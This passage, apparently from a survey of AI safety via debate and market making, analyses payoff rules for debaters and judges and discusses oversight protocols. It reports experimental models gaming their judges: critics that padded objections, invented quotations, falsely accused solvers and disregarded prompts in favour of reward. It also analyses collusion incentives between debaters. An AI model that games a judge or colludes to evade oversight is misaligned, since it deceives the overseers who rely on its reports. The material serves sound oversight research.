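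Rewarding debaters for small gains in the judge's probability can also encourage them to distract the judge. In that experiment the critic learned to pick at ambiguities in the wording of a problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. This occasionally won some of the votes but rarely a majority. A payoff based on the majority vote would have rewarded these quibbles very little, but it also wouldn't have rewarded a sound criticism that won only three votes in eight. A log payoff would have made the quibbles more attractive, because raising the probability from 10% to 20% adds one bit, as much as raising it from 50% to 100%.

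The same property gives the two sides unequal stakes. When the judge's probability for the leading debater rises from 90% to 95%, that debater gains 0.08 bits under the log payoff and the trailing debater loses a full bit. If arguing better takes effort, the trailing debater has more reason to make that effort, and when the judge favors the right answer, the trailing debater is defending the wrong one. Under linear and log-odds payoffs, one side gains exactly what the other loses.

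Arnesen and colleagues tested how much the formula matters in training. They used a form of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, in this case two speeches for the same side of a debate. Ordinary DPO uses only which speech did better. Their version also turns the gap in reward into a target for how strongly the model should prefer the better speech. If the scaling constant were 10, for example, speeches with rewards of 0.3 and 0.4 would give a target of 73% for the better one, while rewards of 0.3 and 0.8 would give 99%.

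Each speech's reward was estimated by playing out the rest of the debate and measuring the judge's confidence. Models trained on the log-odds and the log of that confidence won 71% and 67% of their debates against a model trained with ordinary DPO. Against a model trained on the plain confidence, they won 42% and 41%. Training on the size of the difference in reward between speeches, which ordinary DPO ignores, seems to have mattered more than the choice of formula.

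The narrow win for the linear payoff is weaker evidence. In the tournaments, one model beat another if the judge's average confidence in it was above 50% over two debates with the sides swapped. The linear payoff trains a model to raise that average, so the comparison slightly favours models trained with it. The win rates also measure how persuasive the debaters were, not how often the judge was right.

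A graded payoff requires a judge that gives intermediate probabilities. When Arnesen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to write down its probabilities, its answers were overconfident and clustered near 0% and 100%, which would have made even a linear reward almost binary. They fine-tuned the model on human judgments and used its token probabilities instead.

### A shared interest in doubt

Linear and log-odds payoffs are zero-sum, and subtracting 0.5 from each reward makes winner-takes-all payoffs zero-sum too. Log payoffs are not zero-sum, because the two rewards add up to log₂(p) + log₂(1 − p), which changes with the judge's probability p. The total is −2 when the judge is at 50% and −3.47 when the judge is at 90% for either side, so the debaters' combined payoff is highest when the judge learns nothing and stays at 50%.

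Suppose neither debater knows which of them the judge will favour. If both attack the other's case, the judge finishes at 90% for one of them, and each averages −1.74. If both stay vague, the judge remains at 50% and each gets −1, which both would prefer. But if only one attacks and the judge moves to 90% in its favour, the attacker gets −0.15 and the other gets −3.32. Attacking is therefore better for each debater whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Under a linear payoff, the average reward would be the same whether both attacked or both stayed vague, so they would gain nothing by both staying vague.

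In a single debate between strangers, this shared interest probably does little harm, because neither debater can rely on the other to stay vague. The human debaters in the experiment by Michael and colleagues couldn't see who they were arguing against until afterwards. They also competed on separate leaderboards for correct and incorrect debaters. Any debater who expected to average better than −1, the payoff when the judge stays at 50%, had a reason to refuse any agreement to stay vague.

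The risk that training produces a truce depends on how the developer uses the rewards. If the algorithm compares different speeches against the same opponent, it will reinforce attacks and undermine any truce. But suppose the developer trains several models, lets each debate a copy of itself, and keeps the one with the highest average reward. The developer would then keep a vague model, which would average −1, over an aggressive one, which would average −1.74. Kovařík and Carey warn more generally that debaters may collude by overlooking each other's faults when payoffs are not zero-sum, for example under a rule that penalises both debaters when a debate is inconclusive.

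Debaters rewarded by the log of the judge's probability avoid the kind of gamble described above even when they don't collude. This avoidance seems more likely than collusion to be a problem in practice, because it doesn't require either debater to trust the other.

Paying each debater its own score minus its opponent's removes the shared interest. For log payoffs, the difference is the log-odds. For Brier scores, the difference is

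p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1,

which is the linear payoff again. The log-odds version has no upper or lower limit, so one debate in which the judge reports 99.9% could outweigh many others. A developer who wants a zero-sum payoff without that problem has a good reason to choose the linear one.

Michael and colleagues penalized only the judge for the length of the debate. Penalizing debaters too would have given those who expected to lose a reason to lose sooner, perhaps by arguing badly.

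### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey work out how ideal debaters would behave under a linear payoff in a simplified game called feature debate, of which the switches described earlier were an example. In this game, the world consists of separate facts, or features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The answer to the question is also a number between 0 and 1 that depends on those features, such as the probability that a repair is correct.

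Both debaters know all the facts. They choose their answers at the same time, and then take turns revealing one fact each for a fixed number of rounds, with the first speaker chosen at random. They never lie about a fact, because the judge could check it and penalise them. The judge starts with the correct prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. If the judge's final belief is b and the answers are a₁ and a₂, the first debater receives

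|b − a₂| − |b − a₁|,

and the second receives the negative of this. With answers of 80% and 50% and a final belief of 70%, the first debater is 10 points away and the second is 20, so the first gains 0.1. If the answers are 100% and 0%, the formula reduces to 2b − 1, Kosoy's payoff for two rival answers. (Kovařík and Carey also suggest dividing a fixed reward in inverse proportion to each debater's distance from b. With answers of 100% and 0%, the first debater's share is then exactly b.)

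The best answer depends on who speaks last. Suppose that when both sides play their best, the judge ends at 40% if the debater with the lower answer speaks last and at 70% if the debater with the higher answer does. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are then exactly those from 40% to 70%. For example, suppose a debater answers 90% and the opponent answers 60%. If the debater speaks last, the judge ends at 70% and the debater receives 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. If the debater speaks first, the judge ends at 40% and the debater receives 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The average is −0.2, whereas an answer of 70% would have averaged zero.

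If the debaters answer 40% and 70% in this example, whoever speaks last gains 0.3. A practical test is therefore to repeat a debate with the order reversed. If the payoffs change a lot, the judge's belief depended heavily on who spoke last, and the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. A small change is less informative, because both orders can lead to the same wrong belief.

In this model, if the question depends on no more facts than there are rounds, either debater can reveal all of them alone. The judge must then end at the true answer, which becomes the only optimal one. If there is even one more fact than rounds, the judge's error can be as large as possible.

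Suppose a repair is correct only if it passes ten tests, and the judge thinks that each test is as likely to fail as to pass. The repair passes all ten, but the debate has only five rounds. A debater arguing for the repair can reveal five passes, while the opponent reveals irrelevant facts. The judge then thinks that the repair has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of passing the other five tests. The order of speaking makes no difference. Both debaters know that the repair is correct, but 3% is their only optimal answer because the payoff rewards them for predicting what the judge will believe.

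A debater can also use up the other side's turns. Kovařík and Carey imagine an obscure fact that seems to refute an answer completely, and a second, equally obscure fact that explains the first away. The honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the second fact. If the opponent saves the first fact for the last turn, the honest debater has no time to reply.

Questions are safer when the facts are independent pieces of evidence. Their effects on the judge's log-odds then add up, so it doesn't matter who speaks last and the range of optimal answers shrinks to a single number. That number can still be wrong if the two sides have unequal evidence left over. Short debates can also come close to the truth when a few facts account for most of the answer. These results assume a judge with the right prior and debaters who never make mistakes, so they are better for showing how a debate can fail than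 for predicting how often it will.

### Honest judges and persuasive debaters

The log payoff doesn't make debaters honest, even though it resembles the judge's log score. The judge's score depends on the probability it gives the correct answer, so exaggeration lowers the score on average, but a debater's payoff depends on the probability the judge gives that debater's answer, correct or not. If an honest argument would leave the judge 55% confident in a debater's answer and a false claim would leave the judge 60% confident, the linear, log and log-odds payoffs are all higher for the false claim. Unless the developer also punishes exposed lies or rewards debaters according to the eventual truth, an honest argument earns more only if it is more persuasive.

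The models trained by Kenton and colleagues followed their rewards over their instructions. One prompt told the critic to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and another told it to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, the critic behaved the same way under both prompts. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. When the researchers told the model that wrote the solutions to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore that instruction and solve the problems, because correct solutions were easier to defend.

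Rewarding persuasion still led to more accurate mathematics than training without a critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, and with debate it stayed near its peak instead of falling. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%. Arnesen and colleagues also found that training debaters to win raised their judge's accuracy by about four percentage points, while training consultants to persuade brought no such improvement.

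These gains depended on controlling how the debaters could persuade the judge. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think debate training leads to this kind of exploitation by default unless the rules restrict the players. A limit of 150 words or fewer stopped the critic from dominating but left it less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Early experiments that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

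A model that knows the truth can still have difficulty persuading a judge of it. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade.

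### How much more truth pays

A developer can measure whether honesty is more persuasive by having a model argue for the true answer, then for the false one, and comparing its rewards. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call the gap the agent score difference and define it as

log(p_true) − log(p_false).

p_true is the judge's probability for the true answer after the model argues for it, and p_false is the judge's probability for the false answer after the model argues for that. In the example, these are 0.8 and 0.6, so the difference between their logarithms is 0.29 with natural logarithms, or 0.42 bits. The two probabilities can sum to more than 100% because they come from separate conversations.

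The example also shows why accuracy can be a poor measure of incentives. With a consultant, this judge would accept both the truth and the lie, so it would be right only half the time. A winner-takes-all payoff would give the consultant no reason to prefer the truth, but under a linear or log payoff the truth earns more, even though the judge is no more accurate. Sudhir and colleagues describe the opposite case, a judge who believes whatever a model chooses to say. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time in their tests, so this judge would be very accurate, but a lie would earn as much as the truth.

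In a debate between identical models that write their speeches simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript whichever side the model under test argues. The agent score difference is therefore the judge's log-odds for the true answer. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 and the false one 0.2, the difference is log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits.

A larger difference should make a model more likely to choose the truth. Sudhir and colleagues use a formula for models that respond imperfectly to incentives, in which the odds of arguing for the truth grow exponentially with the difference. With natural logarithms and the formula's temperature set to 1, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 give a 57% chance of choosing the truth, while 0.8 and 0.2 give 80%.

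They tried the measure on 100 grade-school math problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and five stronger setups, some with calculators, as the debaters. They used Brier scores instead of logarithmic scores to avoid infinite values. The squared terms in their formula cancel, leaving 2(p_true − p_false), which lies between −2 and 2.

| What the judge sees | Agent score difference | Implied gap between truth and falsehood |
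|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |
| No arguments | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy with questions (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

Debate gave the strongest incentive to argue for the truth, but most of that incentive existed before anyone argued, because the judge could already solve many of these problems. Debate added only 6 to 9 points. Extra turns made no significant difference, nor did having the debaters speak in sequence instead of simultaneously. On problems that the judge couldn't begin to solve, the incentive would start out much smaller, and nearly all of it would have to come from the debate.

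Consultancy did far worse than a single argument, and Sudhir and colleagues suggest that letting the judge ask questions makes the judge easier to manipulate. The prompts may also have contributed, because consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, and those giving a single argument were not.

In debate, models that earned higher scores overall also tended to have a larger advantage when arguing for the truth. This agrees with Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but the result comes from five debater setups and one judge. The models also argued for falsehoods only because a prompt told them to, and a model that had learned to deceive might argue for them better.

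Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the worst cases as well as the average. Suppose truth beats falsehood by 80 points on nine questions out of ten, and falsehood beats truth by 50 points on the tenth. The average gap is still 67 points, close to the results for debate in the table. A model that could recognise questions like the tenth would earn more by lying on them.

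## Whether a judge's honest belief is a good training signal

In 2020, abramdemski argued that a judge's probability may be a poor signal for training debaters even when the judge reports it honestly. The objection applies to judges who name the likelier answer and to judges who state a probability, as in the related protocol of market making.

abramdemski sets three conditions for any way of judging. Truthful debate must be an equilibrium, debaters who are still far from that equilibrium must earn more as they improve, and real people must be able to judge this way whether the debaters are bad or good. Irving and colleagues had asked judges which debater gave the most true and useful information, which is a question about what the debaters said. An honest belief is only about which answer is right.

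### Weak rewards early in training

An argument that leaves the judge's belief unchanged gets no reward, even if it was a step towards better debating. School debates would have the same problem if judges voted for the side they actually agreed with. They would rarely reward a good argument, because the topics are familiar and little said about them is new.

An honest judge also doesn't have to punish a lie. Catching one debater in a lie doesn't prove that the other is right, and it is only slight evidence of that when both debate badly.

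Finally, the judge can't rely on claims that are too big to check. abramdemski gives the example of a judge who can add only two numbers and must decide the total of a long list. Suppose the list is 7, 5, 9, 4, 8, 6, 3, 10. One debater correctly says the total is 52, and the other says 51. The first gives half-totals of 25 and 27, and the second gives 25 and 26. They disagree about the second half, so the first splits it into 14 and 13, and the second into 14 and 12. The judge adds 3 and 10 and gets 13, so the second debater's 12 is false.

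But the judge has checked only one pair. It can assume that well-trained debaters would challenge a false total for the first half, but it can't assume this early in training. Suppose each debater's answer is right 10% of the time, and that the debaters split totals so carelessly that they make a false sub-claim in 95% of debates when their answer is wrong and in 80% when it is right. After catching the second debater in a false sub-claim, an honest judge gives the first answer a probability of 10.2% and the second 8.6%. If each debater's reward is its own probability minus its rival's, the first debater earns less than 0.02 for exposing the falsehood.

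A judge who named the likelier answer would give the first debater an outright win, but few people could tell 10.2% from 8.6%, so most such verdicts would be guesses. Even with so small a reward, a model judge that gave exactly the same probabilities every time could still teach debaters something, though a noisy judge would need a great many debates to do so.

### Too much trust late in training

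When debaters choose their answers in turn, the first can take the best one and leave the second to defend something worse. A judge who has seen many such debates will expect the first answer to be right and objections to it to be false. abramdemski worries that as debaters become more honest, this judge will simply believe the first one, who then has less reason to stay honest.

A probabilistic verdict can penalize a false statement that wouldn't change a binary verdict, but the penalty is small when the judge is already nearly certain. Suppose the first answer is right 99% of the time, and the opponent exposes a false statement by the first debater in 2% of debates when that answer is right and in 50% when it is wrong. Exposure lowers an honest judge's credence from 99% to about 80%. The first debater would still win a binary verdict, but its linear payoff falls from 0.98 to 0.60. If the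 first answer is right 99.9% of the time, the same exposure lowers the judge's credence only to 97.6%, and the debater's payoff falls by less than 0.05.

abramdemski allows that a moderately trusting judge might avoid both problems, but wants to see an argument for it.

### Two rules that override belief

One alternative comes from school debating, where any claim, including a refutation, stands unless someone refutes it. This helps with the list of numbers because the judge can accept the 25, which nobody disputed. But it also lets the last speaker say almost anything. The second debater could end by claiming that the first four numbers add up to 24, and the first debater would have no turn left to refute it.

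abramdemski later suggested ending debates at random, so that nobody knows which turn is the last. If each turn has a 90% chance of being followed by another, a debater can always expect nine more turns on average. A lie would still go unanswered 10% of the time.

Under the other alternative, the first debater to say something the judge thinks is false loses, and if neither debater does so, the judge gives an honest verdict. This seems to train debaters to stay honest longer and longer, but it also rewards them for saying as little as possible. In abramdemski's illustration, one AI says that the sum is 92 and refuses to explain. Its rival says 91 and offers half-totals of 50 and 41, which the judge can't check. The first AI accuses the rival of lying and wins, because the judge already trusts it more and it has given the judge nothing else to find fault with.

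### Learning from what nobody challenges

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original proposal, replied that the judge should consider which claims the debaters leave unchallenged. If neither debater disputes a claim while several turns remain, the judge can assume that the debater who made it could have defended it in the remaining turns. In the example, the second debater could have challenged the 25 and still had time to split it, so the judge has a reason to accept it. Christiano's approach also deals with the AI that refuses to explain, because a debater who gives reasons beats one who neither gives reasons nor challenges the other's.

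When no turns are left, the judge should give a best guess. Christiano thinks that if a debater then says "X because Y and Z", and the judge can't tell whether Y and Z are true, the judge should only suspect X. The judge can express this suspicion by giving a probability, but not by just naming a winner.

Christiano also sees honest judging as a result of debate working well. If the better answer wins at equilibrium, a judge who knows this will sincerely believe the winner. If debate does work, this answers the worry about equilibrium, but it helps less with early training, when Christiano accepts that the judge's assumption about unchallenged claims will be false. abramdemski remained sceptical, partly because a debater might argue in a circle too large for the debate to expose.

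Christiano referred abramdemski to rules that OpenAI had tested with human debaters in 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which each side makes a few short claims and objects to the other's. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. The next round is about one challenged objection, and whoever wins the final round wins the debate. The judge assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so claims that both accept count as true, and a debater caught lying loses.

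This assumption is often wrong, but if honesty beats every dishonest strategy against an honest opponent, honesty is still the best play, however the judge treats two liars. Barnes and colleagues recognise that training is harder, because a rule that rewards only complete honesty may not reward a debater for lying less. A reader replied that the more dishonest debater tends to be caught first. For example, if one debater tells a detectable lie on 10% of turns and the other on 20%, the second loses about 68% of the time, counting a tie as half a loss. This gives debaters a useful reward for lying less, but only if the judge punishes even irrelevant lies.

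Barnes and colleagues also doubt their own instruction that judges should assume a conceded objection would probably have succeeded. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning benefits from raising any objection with a better chance than that, and the honest debater may concede a bad objection because contesting it is riskier. The right inference from a concession therefore depends on the debaters' strategies, which depend in turn on how the judge interprets concessions.

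### Assigned sides and hidden authors

Vanessa Kosoy defended using the judge's honest opinion as a training signal. To make up for weak rewards early in training, Kosoy suggested giving the debaters other data, such as human debates or observations of human behaviour from which they could learn to predict a judge. Current language models have already been trained on a great deal of human writing before any debate training.

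For the later problem, Kosoy suggested yes-or-no questions with one debater assigned to each side, so that the judge has no reason to trust whoever speaks first. abramdemski agreed that this greatly reduces the problem, but pointed out that it no longer makes sense to ask whether debaters will choose to tell the truth. The question becomes whether a long enough debate will convincingly expose false claims. Assigning sides also works poorly for questions whose best answer is "it depends".

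Kosoy's four-AI scheme, described earlier, still allows free choice of answers but hides from the judge and the two debaters which answer is the proponent's. If the judge gives the proponent's answer probability p and the opponent's answer probability r, the rewards are as follows.

| Opponent's answer | p | r | Proponent (p) | Opponent (−p) | Debater for proponent's answer (p − r) | Debater for opponent's answer (r − p) |
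|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible rival | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Obviously wrong | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.88 | −0.88 |
| Same as the proponent's | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities here are invented, but they illustrate each AI's incentives. The proponent does best with an answer that will survive the debate. The opponent does best with an answer that draws the judge's belief away from the proponent's answer, so it has no reason to repeat that answer. This helps with a problem in simpler versions, where two copies of one model may keep giving the same answer. The debaters have opposite incentives whenever the answers differ.

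Kosoy lets the debaters inspect each other's internal workings but not those of the answer-writers, so neither debater can prove which answer is the proponent's. They might still guess, which abramdemski had raised as a concern about hiding the order of answers. A debater could argue that the rival answer looks as if it was chosen to be close to its own, and if that persuades the judge, the judge goes back to trusting the proponent. The scheme also trains the opponent to invent convincing wrong answers, so the developer would have to make sure the deployed model plays only the proponent.

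### Honest verdicts in practice

Michael and colleagues did not tell their judges to punish lies as heavily as possible, because they expected honest debaters to make mistakes and thought it would sometimes be hard to tell whether anyone had lied. Judges only had to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct. Even so, they usually ruled strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie.

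This is less surprising when one debater must defend the truth and the other a falsehood. If honest debaters were caught in an obvious lie in 2% of debates and dishonest ones in 20%, a judge who starts at 50% should become 91% confident that a debater caught lying is the dishonest one. A judge who reports that belief penalizes lying without needing a special rule. When both debaters lie constantly, as in abramdemski's account of early training, catching one in a lie gives the judge little evidence about which is defending the truth.

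The norm had exceptions. Some dishonest debaters persuaded the judge that their honest opponent had lied. Some honest debaters misread the story, and at least one lied on purpose because it seemed likely to help. In 8% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater was caught saying something false. Michael and colleagues don't say how often judges followed the norm. Many of the participants were competitive debaters, so they may have picked up the norm from competitive debate.

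Training experiments with model judges are also encouraging. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to decide whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the reasoning, and debate training still raised accuracy and kept it high. When they weakened the judge, they could compensate by letting the solver reply to the critic. However, the original judge could solve about 66% of the problems alone, so it often had its own grounds for a verdict, which a judge who can add only two numbers never has.

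### Announcing the rule in advance

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) treats the choice of rule as a mathematical problem. Before the debate, a principal, who acts as the judge, announces a binding rule that sets each debater's chance of winning for every pair of arguments they could make. The principal knows which scenarios are possible, how likely each is and which arguments each debater could make in it, but not which scenario is real. The debaters each make one argument at the same time, choosing the one that gives them the best chance of winning. They can't fake an argument, because the principal can verify it. When the principal only wants to identify the debater who deserves to win, the rule's error is the probability that the other debater wins.

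Their main example is a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage were more often followed by higher or lower productivity. Of 40 increases, 32 support one side and 8 the other, but the politician doesn't know which side has the 32. Two economists each submit four examples. Either side can always find four, so a politician who simply weighs these examples stays at 50%.

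The politician can do better by announcing a preference for something irrelevant, such as countries with seven letters in their names, because the economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that qualify. A random ranking of all possible sets of four works even better. The economist with 32 examples can make 35,960 sets, while the weaker economist can make only 70. If the economist with the higher-ranked set wins, the weaker one wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%.

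If the economists know each other's examples, the error can be below 0.004%. In advance, the politician randomly highlights about 0.45% of the possible sets for each side and announces that highlighted sets beat the rest. If both sides present highlighted sets, the winner is decided by a coin toss, also made in advance for each pairing. The weaker side usually has at most one highlighted set available, while the stronger side has about 160 and can almost always find one that beats it.

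An honest judge who had announced no rule would ignore rankings and the lengths of country names. Announcing the rule changes which examples the economists choose, and their choices then show who had more examples to choose from. The gain comes from better evidence, so an honest judge who knew about the announcement could learn from that evidence too.

Heckett and Conitzer also give an example where following the more likely answer is a mistake. In a simplified version, the possible arguments are rock, paper, scissors and a document. In 90% of cases, each debater has only one of rock, paper and scissors, and the deserving debater has the one that wins by the usual rules. In another 6%, both debaters have all three, but the undeserving one also has the document. In the last 4%, the deserving debater has only the document and the undeserving one has the other three.

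| Announced rule for the document against another argument | Error in the 6% case | Error in the 4% case | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document loses | half the time | always | 7% |
| The document wins | always | never | 6% |
| Toss a coin | half the time | half the time | 5% |

If the undeserving debater shows the document whenever it can, a debater who shows it is 60% likely to be undeserving. A judge who always picked the side more likely to be deserving would therefore rule against that debater and be wrong in 7% of all cases, whereas the coin toss is wrong in 5%. Heckett and Conitzer prove that no deterministic rule can get the error below 5.6%.

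A judge who ruled according to belief would also have trouble settling on a verdict. If debaters who showed the document always lost, undeserving debaters would stop showing it, and it would then be a sure sign that a debater deserved to win. The judge's belief stays at 50% only if undeserving debaters show the document exactly two-thirds of the time. A judge who announces a coin toss doesn't need to know how often they show it.

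Designing a good rule is difficult in general. Computing the error of a given rule is quick relative to the size of the game's description, but deciding whether any rule has zero error is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases. The description can also be enormous, as in the politician example, where the rule covers about 65 million possible sets for each economist. The low errors in that example also require the deserving side to have many more arguments, but a false answer to a hard question may have plenty of plausible ones. Finally, the model assumes that debaters respond perfectly to the rule, so it doesn't address abramdemski's concern about how they learn.

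### One report for the user, another for the debaters

A judge may misreport its belief to discourage debaters from lying. Suppose the first debater has lied, but the judge still thinks that debater's answer is 80% likely to be right. Reporting 20% would punish the lie, but it would also mislead the user and lower the judge's expected log score by 1.2 bits. The judge could instead give the user an honest probability and the debaters a separate reward, with the developer scoring the probability by a proper rule.

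Michael and colleagues score judges and debaters with different formulas, but both formulas use the same reported probability. Fully separating the two scores would let the debaters' reward depend on other things. For example, the reward could be the linear payoff minus a penalty for each exposed lie. If a false claim raises the judge's probability from 55% to 60%, the debater gains 0.10. With a 20% chance of exposure, a penalty above 0.50 would make the lie reduce the debater's expected reward, even if exposure didn't lower the judge's probability.

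If judges wrongly uphold an accusation of lying 5% of the time, an honest debater facing a penalty of 0.50 loses an average of 0.025 per accusation. The accuser must receive that amount to keep the game zero-sum, and therefore gains on average by accusing everyone. The developer could deduct points for failed accusations. A deduction of about 0.03 would remove the gain in this example, but it would also discourage some accurate accusations. Indiscriminate accusation is a realistic concern, since the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues often tried to win over the judge with capital letters and talk of a catastrophic flaw.

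The second output also needs its own checks. The developer can score the user's report against ground truth about the final answer, but can't use that ground truth to check whether the judge applied the penalty correctly. For that, they would need people to label individual statements as true or false, which may be as hard as answering the original question. Using a second model for the rewards would also add to the cost of judging.

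Separate rewards could make the user's report less informative too. Debaters who get more reward for not being caught in a lie than for changing the judge's belief may say too little to help the judge. The developer would also need a new argument that honest answers win at equilibrium, because one that assumes rewards based on the judge's belief would no longer apply.

Some developers don't need to show users the judge's verdict. Kenton and colleagues use it only for training and keep only the solver's first answer at deployment. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solver's answers are correct. In that setting, a developer can choose whichever reward rule produces the most accurate solver on questions with known answers, even if the judge's probabilities are badly calibrated. If users will also read the verdict, the developer has to test its calibration on debates between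 the trained debaters, because a new reward rule changes the arguments that the judge sees.

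## Protocols in which a trained model states the probability

In the debates described so far, the judge states the probability, so a user needs both a debate and a judge to get one. In two other protocols, an AI model outputs the probability instead. In market making, a model predicts what a judge would believe after hearing all the arguments. In prover-estimator debate, a model estimates how likely each part of an argument is to be true.

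### Predicting where the judge will end up

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a training procedure with two models and a human judge. One model, the predictor, predicts the judge's final probability. The other, the arguer, writes an argument meant to change that prediction, and can query the predictor to find out what would change it. The predictor reads the argument and predicts again. This repeats until the predictions stop changing or the rounds run out. The judge then reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, h.

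If pₜ is the prediction in round t, the two losses for that round are

predictor: −h log₂ pₜ − (1 − h) log₂(1 − pₜ)

arguer: −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

The predictor's loss is the negative of the log score, with the judge's final probability h in place of the ground truth. It is lowest when the prediction pₜ equals h. If the judge is equally likely to finish at 20% or 90%, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is 55%. The arguer's reward is the size of the change its argument causes in the prediction, in either direction. There is no prediction after the last argument, so h can be used instead.

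Suppose the question is whether a software repair is correct, and the judge finishes at 80%.

| Round | Prediction | Predictor's loss | Argument | Next prediction | Arguer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.85 | The repair fails a test | 30% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.49 | The test used the wrong version of a library | 75% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.73 | The repair passes with the right version | 80% (the judge) | 0.05 |

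The lowest possible loss here is 0.72. The predictor does worst in round 2, because it shifts its probability too far in response to an argument that the arguer could itself refute. With training, it should learn to account for the refutation and output about 80% from the start, which would leave the arguer almost nothing to gain. The developer then discards the arguer and deploys the predictor, which gives users a probability without a debate or a judge.

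The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets. The predictor posts a price, and the arguer resembles a trader who can influence the event being traded. A trader who can push the price from 40 cents to 60 buys "yes" first and makes 50%. One who can push it from 40 cents to 20 buys "no" at 60 cents and makes 33%. If the price stays steady while traders are free to push it, they probably have no way left to move it far.

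### A settled belief can be false

A stable prediction therefore means that, according to the predictor, no further argument would change the judge's mind much. The judge may still be wrong, since neither loss includes the ground truth. Suppose the arguments leave the judge 90% sure of a false claim. A prediction of 90% then has a loss of 0.47, while a prediction of 10%, which is closer to the truth, has a loss of 3.0. Hubinger accepts that, as in debate, the judge may find false arguments more convincing than true ones. Stability also depends on the arguer's skill, because a weak arguer may miss an argument that would have changed the prediction.

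Hubinger proposes saving a copy of the arguer with each argument. In later rounds, the arguer can question the copy and look for contradictions or signs of deception in its internal workings. Exposing a lie would change the prediction and earn the arguer a reward. Once the predictor learns that lies get exposed, telling a lie would no longer change its prediction.

For open-ended questions, the predictor can assign a probability to each answer the judge might write. Hubinger argues that the judge then hears every position that might be convincing, whereas a debate covers only the two that the debaters chose.

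### An arguer that keeps earning

Katja Grace had earlier proposed buying truth from a liar by paying whenever the liar's information changes the buyer's mind. According to Hubinger, Paul Christiano concluded that this would fail because the liar could earn more by releasing the information in small pieces.

Under Hubinger's reward, splitting the evidence pays only if the pieces point in different directions. Moving a prediction from 50% to 90% earns 0.40 in total whether it takes one step or four. But suppose there are five pieces of evidence on each side, all equally strong, and that the first would move the prediction from 50% to 60%. An arguer that gives all the evidence for one side and then all the evidence for the other moves the prediction to 88% and back, and earns 0.77. An arguer that alternates single pieces moves it ten points ten times and earns 1.0. (This assumes a predictor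 that takes each piece at face value.)

Hubinger's remedy is to make the arguer myopic, so that it cares only about the current round and immediately uses everything that pushes the prediction in one direction. The predictor must be myopic too, since it could otherwise choose early predictions that steer the discussion towards an easily predicted outcome. Hubinger considers this requirement an advantage over debate. A debater has to plan several moves ahead, so a developer must check that its plans stop at the end of the debate. In market making, any sign of planning beyond the current round is a warning. Nobody has shown that developers can reliably check for such planning.

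Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with a case in which even a myopic arguer keeps being rewarded. The models can see a large number of tossed coins, and the judge must estimate how many are heads but can look at only one coin per round. The judge counts each unseen coin as half a head. Suppose 70 of 100 coins are heads and the debate lasts ten rounds. If the arguer reveals coins at random, the judge will finish at about 52, from seven visible heads and 90 unseen coins. The predictor should therefore start at 52, although it can see that the answer is 70. Each coin then moves the prediction up or down by about 0.4 on average, so the arguer gets some reward in every round. If the predictor always said 70, the arguer would get no reward, but the predictor would be wrong about the judge's final answer.

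Hubinger answered that a misleading argument no longer helps the debater who makes it once another argument can undo it. Shah pointed out that this requires enough rounds to make the other argument, and that ten rounds are too few to show 100 coins.

### What the judge has to check

Shah also argued that market making can settle fewer questions than debate. The judge in the earlier example can add only two numbers at a time. In a debate over the total of a million numbers, the debaters can narrow their disagreement to one addition in about twenty rounds. In market making, nobody defends the rival total, so the judge has no reason to trust a claim about half the list and would have to see about a million additions. In complexity terms, Shah compared market making to NP, the class of problems whose answers have a proof short enough to check. Debate corresponds to PSPACE, which includes NP and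 is probably much larger.

Hubinger responded by letting the arguer cite the predictor's own predictions. In the list used earlier (7, 5, 9, 4, 8, 6, 3, 10), suppose the predictor gives 25 and 27 for the two halves but 51 for the whole. The arguer quotes the first two figures, and the judge adds them to get 52, which shows that 51 is wrong. The same argument works at every level, down to lists of a single number, which the judge can read directly. A predictor that leaves the arguer nothing to exploit must therefore be right about every list. Hubinger thinks the method might extend to any question a computer could eventually settle.

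Shah objected that the judge would be relying on unverified figures, many of them wrong early in training. These figures could also support each other in a circle, with a prediction that 2 + 5 = 8 justifying the claim that 8 − 5 = 2, and vice versa. The judge can prevent this in arithmetic by accepting only figures for shorter lists, but most questions don't divide so neatly into simpler ones. Both of them wanted to see experiments.

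### Market making without the judge

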